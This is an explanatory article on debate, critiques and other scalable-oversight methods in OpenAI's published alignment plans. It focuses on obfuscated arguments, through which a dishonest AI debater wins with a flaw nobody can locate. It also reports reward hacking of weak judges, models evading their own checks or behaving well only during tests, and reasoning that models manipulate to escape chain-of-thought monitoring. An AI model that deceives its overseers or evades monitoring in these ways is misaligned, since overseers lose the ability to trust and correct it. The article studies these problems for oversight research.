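# Debate and amplified oversight in the published alignment plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

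## Debate, amplified oversight and flaws that nobody can locate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems attack each other's answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included debate in their published plans for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. How much they rely on it matters, because debate has a known weakness that nobody has fully fixed. An AI can sometimes win with a false argument whose faulty step neither side can find.

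### When people can no longer tell good outputs from bad

Much of the training behind today's chatbots relies on human ratings. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the original model towards answers the reward model scores highly. The raters do not have to be able to do the task themselves. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Viewers can tell a good backflip from a bad one, even though few people could steer the robot's joints by hand.

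The arrangement fails when raters cannot recognise a good answer either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety approach, gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts, each of which might be several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that a contract achieves what the clients wanted, and training requires many such judgements. The paper proposes using a second AI to look for flaws. If it can point to a few bad lines, a lawyer can read those lines and quickly decide whether they defeat the contract's purpose.

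Google DeepMind calls this kind of help amplified oversight. Other researchers mostly say scalable oversight, meaning methods of judging AI outputs that should keep working as the AI becomes more capable than its overseers. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood every reason the AI had for its output and could reflect on the decision without limit.

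If a model keeps training with a judge who can't reliably assess its answers, it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind showed this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model does the rating.) They trained a model on a weaker model's verdicts and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's scores kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose for a while and then fell.

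### One debate, from answer to reward

In the 2018 version of the game, both AI systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. This puts Alaska ahead until Bob points out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. Each system gives only the reply that most weakens the other's case, so the debate follows one line through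 an enormous tree of possible arguments.

This narrowing makes the judge's job manageable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2026) describes how it might work with software. One AI writes a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces through the function and defends the result. The reviewer then disputes what one library call in that trace does. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the documentation does not match the version in use. A human can then look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

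When the argument is a long chain of reasoning, a debater states what it has established by its midpoint, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Eight rounds of this are enough to narrow a 200-step argument to a single step.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep the story consistent with whatever facts the opponent might raise, whereas the opponent needs to find only one hole. If the claim holds, training on the game should make honesty the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question, but they also offered some theory. A judge limited to quick calculations, checking answers alone, can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once someone has found them. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that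 includes far harder problems, such as working out perfect play in long board games. However, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an opponent's argument, and real systems cannot always do that.

Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments use a simplified form of the game. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob reads it and writes a critique, with a limit of 50 to 150 words depending on the run. A weaker model acts as judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob gets the remainder, so if six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model plays both parts and learns from both. One critique leaves little room to narrow the dispute, so the judge still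 has to make sense of the whole solution. Kenton and colleagues also tried adding a rebuttal.

The blog version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, explains that when such a model goes into use, its developers would keep only Alice's first answer and drop everything after it. Bob's role is to make the reward accurate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not mind if Bob argues against a sound solution, as long as the pressure improves Alice's answers.

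### Two related methods

Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants in stages to help a human rate the work of other AI systems. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the example of an AI that learns to write fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole book to give each score. The developers therefore first train assistants on easier jobs, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar, and those assistants help the person rate the novels. Systems trained at one stage can then help rate harder tasks at the next. The method assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by the early assistants would grow from stage to stage.

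Iterated amplification works on questions instead of ratings. In the scheme that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes the copies better helpers for the next, harder question. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on debate, described the result on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a model that imitates a whole tree of helpers, with more levels as the process repeats. Unlike debaters, who answer subquestions to defend a position, the helpers have no stake in the overall answer. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, using a program instead of a person, so it remained unclear whether people could break up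 real problems well enough.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described what happened when people played the debate game, arguing over physics problems in front of judges who found the problems hard. The researchers repeatedly changed the rules to block dishonest debaters' tricks, such as evading questions or shifting the meaning of an ambiguous statement. But they had no fix for one problem: a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could build such an argument for every physics question in the study.

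In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the bad steps are, including the one who wrote the argument. A few bad steps, perhaps just one, invalidate the whole argument, which is so long that a search is unlikely to find them. Such a step is an unlocatable flaw, meaning that no participant can point to it with feasible effort.

It may seem odd that anyone could write a false argument without knowing where it goes wrong. Alongside an example about prime factors, Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks another statement A that, as far as either side can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and then asserts two things:

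- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is wrong, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true. The debater can defend each assertion the same way, using a new statement that is equally likely to be true or false each time. After two rounds there are four claims, exactly one of them false. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, still with only one false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. In ordinary debates, the debater can use a looser version of this method, choosing a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that has roughly even odds of being true if the answer being defended is wrong.

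Suppose an argument has 200 steps, every step matters, and exactly one is false. Neither debater knows which one, and the judge has time to check only one step. If the opponent challenges a step at random, the chance of finding the false one is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The chance rises only in proportion to the number of steps checked, so a 90% chance requires the judge to check 180 steps, nearly the whole argument. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because the opponent has to guess each time which half contains the false step.

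If the opponent knows that step 137 is the false one, the judge only has to check that step, even if the judge could not have found the flaw alone. Alice's objection about the passport worked this way, and so did the reviewer's point about the library version. Irving and colleagues designed debate to expose this sort of flaw, which the opponent can see but the judge cannot.

Honest debaters may need long arguments too. A sound argument can also have 200 essential steps, and a dishonest opponent can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge trusts such arguments until someone shows an error, obfuscated ones will get through, but distrusting them all would also exclude sound ones. Writing out every step is often impossible because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, a calculation that is short for an AI can become infeasibly long in a form that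 a human can judge.

Some long arguments are much safer than others, though. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that people would accept if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of the papers she cites at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie, and nine independent random checks raise that chance above 90%. But if Alice cites just 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob has to check all 50.

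| Argument | What the opponent knows | Chance that one check exposes the lie | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, all essential, one false | Which step is false | 100% | 1 |
| 200 steps, all essential, one false | Only that some step is false | 0.5% | 180 |
| Two thirds of papers cited, at most half in real support | Only that the claim is false | At least 25% | 9 at most |

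The danger therefore comes from arguments whose conclusion fails if any step is wrong, not from length alone. Li and colleagues are among those who have designed debate rules to stop such arguments from winning.

An obfuscated argument is a worse failure than an ordinary mistake, because the judge approves a conclusion that both AI systems know is false. Barnes and Christiano wanted a procedure that would let people learn anything a model knows, and obfuscated arguments prevent this. Training could then reinforce obfuscation. If the judge sides with Alice whenever the checked step holds up, a lying Alice wins and is rewarded in 199 of every 200 debates in the example above. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that debaters are likely to start using obfuscated arguments in some settings, partly because such arguments emerged naturally in the human experiments.

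Barnes and Christiano suspect that iterated amplification has the same limitation. A model may break a question into subquestions that include some it does not know how to answer, and telling such a breakdown from a good one can require unpacking the entire tree. Recursive reward modelling also divides up the work of evaluation, so it probably has some version of the problem. Switching from debate to either method therefore might not avoid it.

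### Two questions for each plan

How much an unlocatable flaw matters depends on what else in a company's plan would prevent harm if debate failed. It also helps to know what the company says about such flaws, or leaves readers to infer.

Debate is a *guarantee* in a plan if nothing else there would reliably prevent serious harm after a debate reached the wrong verdict. It is a *layer* if other safeguards could still prevent that harm. "Guarantee" describes how much the plan depends on debate, and the term applies even if the company has very poor grounds for relying on it.

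Counting the other methods in a plan is not enough to answer the first question. Irving and colleagues expected in 2018 that debate would need other methods beside it, for example to cope with situations unlike those in training. Such methods cover problems that debate does not address, but they may do nothing about a false argument that the judge has accepted. A technique that extends the judge's verdicts to new situations would also extend the error. Debate is one layer among several only if another safeguard works when the verdict is wrong. Denying an AI access to a critical computer system might qualify, since the restriction holds whatever the judge believed. A monitor that refers its hardest cases to another debate would not help much with those cases.

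*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a company would have to establish to rely on debate this heavily. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer must show that training has brought the debaters close to their best play, and that debaters who play this well rarely give wrong answers. The error rate must also stay low while the system is in use, and the setting must tolerate the errors that remain.

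One key assumption is that there are no obfuscated arguments. Without it, the developer loses the limit on errors and can no longer argue that the remaining errors are tolerable. The sketch's other protections, such as an offline data centre for the AI's experiments, mainly limit the harm from occasional errors. Debate comes close to being a guarantee in this sketch, but Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

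The second question is most pressing where a company uses debate as a guarantee, because a flaw that nobody can locate can then lead directly to harm. A company that uses debate as one layer can leave the problem open for a time, provided that another safeguard can stop the harm without first finding the faulty step. If a company's plan does not mention obfuscated arguments, the answer depends on whether anything else in the plan could block a harmful action that a judge had wrongly approved.

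## OpenAI's 2022 and 2023 plans: assisted evaluation first, debate as one option

By 2022, four years after its researchers proposed debate, OpenAI's main direction was recursive reward modelling. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu listed this method, debate and iterated amplification as techniques the company wanted to use once people could no longer judge AI outputs unaided. They wrote that current work followed recursive reward modelling, and they did not discuss debate further.

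Leike's earlier career may help explain the choice. Before joining OpenAI in early 2021, he spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and recursive reward modelling (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP). But OpenAI did not treat the methods as rivals. Two months before the plan came out, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) called AI help for human evaluators an important pillar of the company's strategy and traced the idea to work on both debate and recursive reward modelling.

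### The 2022 plan

The plan has three parts. The first is training with human feedback, which OpenAI had already used for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times its size. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, along with about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, because some results would be too hard for people to evaluate.

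The second part is to train AI models that help people evaluate. One of OpenAI's models wrote chapter summaries so that a person could rate the summary of a whole book more quickly. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links for checking facts, and a third wrote critical comments on its own summaries. None of these models faced a second AI arguing the other side. The critic does roughly what Bob does in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, but it is not rewarded for beating an opponent.

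The third part is to have AI do alignment research. OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. It aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. The post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this "a more modest goal" than solving every alignment problem. Human researchers would gradually shift from doing alignment research to reviewing the AI's work. OpenAI expected this to work because it believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than doing it, especially with AI assistance.

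Assisted evaluation therefore supplies the ratings that train the AI researcher and later helps people decide whether to trust its research. Suppose the AI researcher proposes a training method for its successor, with a 200-step argument that the method is safe, but one step is false. If the reviewers and their assistants cannot find the false step and accept the argument, the company may train the successor with a method that does not work. OpenAI pointed out that an AI researcher would not need unrestricted internet access and could have narrower abilities than a general-purpose system. Those restrictions would limit what it could do by itself, but people could still act on its false conclusion.

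AI-assisted evaluation as a whole was almost guaranteed a place in this plan, but debate was not, because OpenAI could have dropped it and carried on with recursive reward modelling.

OpenAI acknowledged that it was underinvesting in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, and in robustness, which means getting models to behave well in unusual or hostile conditions. Work in those areas might have produced a check that did not require evaluators to follow an argument. OpenAI also warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases, inconsistencies or vulnerabilities in the assistant. If an assistant regularly overlooks one kind of mistake, the people who rely on it will overlook it too, and training will then reward models for making that mistake.

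Other doubts concerned the strategy itself. The hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with producing a good training signal, although OpenAI thought such a signal would still be necessary. A sudden jump in AI abilities could make lessons from models like InstructGPT less useful. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first.

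The list omits obfuscated arguments, although Barnes and Christiano had described them two years earlier. The warning about flawed assistants covers a different problem. Even an unbiased assistant that was honestly trying to help could not point to the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because the flaw cannot be located.

### AI critics and planted flaws

OpenAI had some evidence that assistance worked. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written critiques to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game.

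The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws in summaries as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could use, edit or ignore them. The summaries came from the model, from people summarising honestly, and from people trying to hide a flaw. With assistance, people found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but people also found more major and critical ones.

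Saunders and colleagues checked whether people listed more flaws with help only because they accepted bad suggestions. They used the deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers had recorded the flaw they hid. People found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with eight suggestions, so they still missed it more than half the time. The researchers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted people valid, against 73% without assistance, so the extra criticism was about as sound as the rest.

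These tests needed somebody who knew where the flaw was. They resemble a debate in which the opponent can identify step 137 as the false one and only has to show it to the judge. The results provide little evidence about a flaw that its own author cannot locate. Summarisation was also easy to supervise. OpenAI acknowledged that people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer contained a flaw with how well they could describe the flaw. The models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The researchers inferred that even large models can detect flaws that they can't or don't describe.

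Such a critic leaves the judge with little to check, like a debater that can detect an error in an argument but can't locate it. But the causes may differ. Better training might teach a critic to describe a flaw in a one-paragraph summary, whereas with an obfuscated argument neither AI can locate the flawed step.

### The 2023 plan: an automated alignment researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team was led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning it. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July.

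The third part of the 2022 plan had now become the central goal. OpenAI wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. On scalable oversight, the announcement mentions only using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It does not name debate, recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification.

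OpenAI also no longer relied on assisted evaluation alone. It proposed to train the automated researcher, validate the result, and then test the whole process. The table lists the five kinds of work this involved. OpenAI did not discuss obfuscated arguments, so the last column is an inference from the purpose of each kind of work.

| Part of the 2023 plan | Purpose | Possible use after evaluators reward a false argument |
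|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Produce a training signal for tasks that are hard for people to evaluate | None, since this is the part that has failed |
| Generalisation | Understand and control how a model extends its training to tasks nobody can supervise | Might lead the model past the evaluators' mistake, or might spread it |
| Robustness | Search automatically for problematic behaviour | Might turn up other cases in which the model argues for something false |
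| Automated interpretability | Search automatically for problems inside the model | Might show that the model does not believe its own conclusion |
| Adversarial testing | Train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that the other techniques detect them | Would show in advance whether the checks work |

If training had rewarded a model for obfuscated arguments, testers could give it questions whose answers they already knew. They would see that its conclusions were false without having to find the faulty steps, and could then reject or retrain it. For questions with no known answer, they would need evidence from inside the model.

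The tests with deliberately misaligned models were meant to show how far such checks could be trusted. Researchers might, for instance, train a model to defend false claims with long arguments and then see whether their tools detected this. Success would be evidence mainly about the kinds of misalignment that people know how to produce. OpenAI also said that some of its assumptions might fail in future, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A model able to do that might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted.

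In OpenAI's published plans, assisted evaluation had thus changed from something close to a guarantee into one layer among several. In 2023 the other layers were research projects, and OpenAI said it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system. It added that a solution would have to include evidence strong enough to convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

### Could a strong model outgrow its supervisor's mistakes?

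The generalisation part of the plan produced a paper within months. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed judgements. Debate and critiques are meant to improve those judgements, but Burns and colleagues left them unchanged. They hoped that the strong model would outperform its supervisor because it already had a good deal of knowledge about the task, which training only needed to elicit.

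No one could test this with superhuman models, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Next they trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success as the share of the gap between the weak and strong models that the imperfectly taught model closed:

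share recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers, a strong model that scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers has recovered half the gap.

That was roughly the result on 22 standard language datasets when a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the strong model to make confident predictions. They also tested chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. None of their methods worked consistently in all three settings. Results were particularly poor on the preference task, which is a concern for a plan that trains models on evaluators' preferences.

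The approach has some appeal for obfuscated arguments because the strong model represents the conclusion as false and could in principle learn from the judge's other verdicts to report the truth even where the judge was fooled. It could equally learn to report whatever the judge will accept. Burns and colleagues warned that copying the supervisor's errors may be harder to prevent in future models, which will probably represent human behavior in detail, than it was in their experiments. The strong models had also been pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so good human-level answers may have been unusually easy to draw out, and superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit.

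### The end of the Superalignment team

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

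Leike wrote after resigning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, responded by thanking Leike and calling for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. By Kahn's account, this meant much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

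The dispute was about priorities and resources, so it does not show that assisted evaluation had failed as a method or that debate would have done better. But it left OpenAI without the group responsible for combining the parts of the 2023 plan, three years before the company's deadline.

### Critics for computer code

A month later, members of the former team published a more realistic test of AI critics, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Each critique quotes a piece of the code and explains what is wrong with it.

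To get difficult examples, the researchers paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT and explain each one in writing. The contractors had access to an AI critic and aimed for bugs that it would miss in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Each rater already knew of at least one real bug in the code. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.

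The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example, but CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent problems much more often than people did. When reviewers started from its comments and edited them, their critiques were fuller than those people wrote alone and had fewer false alarms than the model's own.

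McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one human rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these reviews the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers by that much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but it does show that OpenAI's ordinary ratings were missing real mistakes.

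McAleese and colleagues list limitations that bear directly on unlocatable flaws. Most of the code samples were short. Real bugs can spread across many lines and be hard to localise or explain, but the study did not look at such cases. A single critique may also be much weaker than a procedure with several rounds, such as debate. The researchers described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and did not know whether the later steps would work. They also did not test whether models trained with the critic's help write better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

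In another OpenAI project that year, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to make the arguments themselves easier to check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They trained two models in alternating rounds on grade-school mathematics problems. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it.

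The verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on those meant to be helpful but less accurate on those meant to deceive. This training might steer an honest model away from arguments that nobody can follow, but it also produces a more skilful deceiver. Grade-school problems are too short to show what would happen on problems with hundreds of steps.

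### OpenAI's later statements

OpenAI has since described its general approach in *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement that refers to o1, its first reasoning model. One principle is defence in depth, by which OpenAI wants to stack safeguards so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed. It lists several kinds of safety training, continuous monitoring after release, and information security.

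In the same statement, OpenAI gives AI-written critiques as an example of a method that should improve as models improve. In a passage on scalable oversight, it discusses better interfaces for supervising AI systems, and systems that notice when they are uncertain and ask a person. It does not mention debate. OpenAI still believes that people can use more intelligent AI to help align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".

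The system that most clearly follows from the 2022 plan is an AI that reviews code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CriticGPT that can read a whole software project and run the code. CriticGPT was given only short snippets and was not suitable for everyday use. The new reviewer checks every code change proposed inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. When it comments on a change at OpenAI, the author alters the code 52.7% of the time. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz presented the system as "scalable oversight in practice".

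OpenAI designed the reviewer to stay quiet about doubtful problems, because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding when a comment is worthwhile:

value = (chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a missed bug would waste 100 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 50 − 10 − 10 = 30 minutes on average. If the reviewer knows only that one of 200 steps is faulty and picks one at random, the comment loses about 29 minutes on average, so the reviewer should stay silent. Commenting only when it saves time on average makes sense for daily engineering, but that rule would keep the reviewer from pointing to any particular step in an obfuscated argument. Running the code might still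 reveal that something is wrong, but most arguments in words can't be tested that way.

During training, OpenAI uses a different checker, which tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and is allowed to be oversensitive. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, it might learn to evade its own checks, and the company monitors for this. The researchers have no clean way to measure it, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to edits. Comments led to edits 46% of the time on code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% of the time on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues took this as a sign that the reviewer remained similarly effective on both, although this measure does not count bugs that the reviewer missed.

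They said a clean review does not prove that code is safe. They described the reviewer as one layer of defence alongside others, including behavioural tests and monitoring of a model's reasoning and internal activity. They saw a serious risk that teams would come to treat the reviewer as a guarantee.

By September 2026, OpenAI was relying on a different method, chain-of-thought monitoring, to find out whether its alignment training had worked. This means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that this had been its "primary bet". OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that the company could rely on the method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with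 messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

AI evaluators also have a large role in training. OpenAI's 2022 plan was for an AI assistant to help a person reach a verdict, but according to Pachocki, an AI now usually judges whether a model's actions fit a written set of principles, and the model is rewarded accordingly. Pachocki considered this effective on average but brittle, because it depends on how many situations the training covers. Neither the essay nor 20 recent titles in *Research and releases*, OpenAI's index of safety and alignment work, mention debate, though monitoring is a frequent subject in the index. OpenAI may still use debate in unpublished work.

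OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher. Pachocki listed building one and working with it on alignment as top priorities for the company, but he also argued that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI's people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours, and researchers rarely handed them high-level planning. OpenAI's staff thus still review a growing amount of research done by AI, as the 2022 plan described. Pachocki wanted to keep people involved as that research speeds up, but did not name a method for helping them judge results that they cannot follow.

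## How OpenAI's researchers answered the problem of unlocatable flaws

OpenAI's official plans do not discuss obfuscated arguments, but Jan Leike, who helped write the 2022 plan and later co-led the Superalignment team, discussed them in his own name. His fullest answer is in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 post on his personal blog, and he returned to the subject in a 2023 forum comment. He was defending OpenAI's approach in both places, but his statements did not commit the company to anything.

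Leike's forum comment answered Wei Dai, who had asked on LessWrong whether obfuscated arguments had put researchers off debate and iterated amplification. Leike wrote that he didn't understand why the problem had changed so many people's minds, and that he had never seen a good reason to believe debate, iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. He also did not expect obfuscated arguments to be "a big blocker for a while" in alignment research. He guessed that outsiders had heard little about debate because language models had not yet been good enough to do much more than write critiques. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reprinted the exchange in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* and criticised Leike's case at length.

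Leike also confirmed that OpenAI meant to keep working on these methods, which its 2023 announcement had not named. He expected scalable oversight to solve much of the problem of aligning an automated researcher, but not all of it.

### Far enough to supervise alignment research

In the 2022 post, Leike treated obfuscated arguments as examples of tasks where checking an answer is much harder than producing one. He agreed that recursive reward modelling would work badly on such tasks, and he did not say that he could fix obfuscated arguments. But OpenAI needed the method to last only until it could supervise a large amount of alignment research. AI systems could then help find better methods for their more capable successors.

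This argument depends on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to do. Leike thought evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. He noted that most computer scientists believe many formal problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. He also said that football fans can tell which team is winning even if they play badly themselves, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build.

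Leike's closest comparison was with academic research. He estimated that a paper takes its authors more than 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12. Even so, when NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested how consistent its reviewing was, review committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones.

Mowshowitz called the 77% figure "pretty terrible". When two committees disagree about a paper, one of them must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of the verdicts were mistaken. He also objected to the comparison of hours, because much of the work behind a research paper is routine. Painting a house likewise takes much longer than deciding whether the new colour looks good, but most of that time goes on painting rather than choosing the colour.

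The agreement rate has another weakness as evidence when flaws are unlocatable. If nobody can find the false step in an argument, every committee might approve it, and the committees would then agree because they had all missed the same error.

Leike accepted that examples from other fields could not prove his claim about alignment research. He added that if the claim were false, human research would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved alignment would be unable to convince others. That is a reasonable point about honest researchers, but an AI trained on reviewers' verdicts may be rewarded for persuading reviewers to accept false claims.

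### Proving that a flaw exists without finding it

Leike tested his view on the prime number example that Barnes and Christiano had used. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself. Suppose a dishonest debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater can split the possible divisors into many ranges and assert that each range contains none. At least one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who cannot factor the number does not know which. It seems that the opponent has to produce a divisor, which may be infeasible for a number hundreds of digits long.

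Leike's post points out a way round this. An AI assistant could explain to the evaluators how a statistical test for prime numbers works, and the evaluators could then accept the test's result as sufficient evidence.

The simplest of these tests uses a theorem of Fermat's. If a number *p* is a prime other than 2, then 2 to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Any other remainder proves that *p* is not prime. Testing 91 therefore means finding the remainder when 2⁹⁰ is divided by 91. Squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time avoids having to write out 2⁹⁰, which has 28 digits.

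| Power of 2 | Calculation | Remainder on division by 91 |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵ | 32 | 32 |
| 2¹¹ | 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 | 46 |
| 2²² | 46 × 46 = 2,116 | 23 |
| 2⁴⁵ | 23 × 23 × 2 = 1,058 | 57 |
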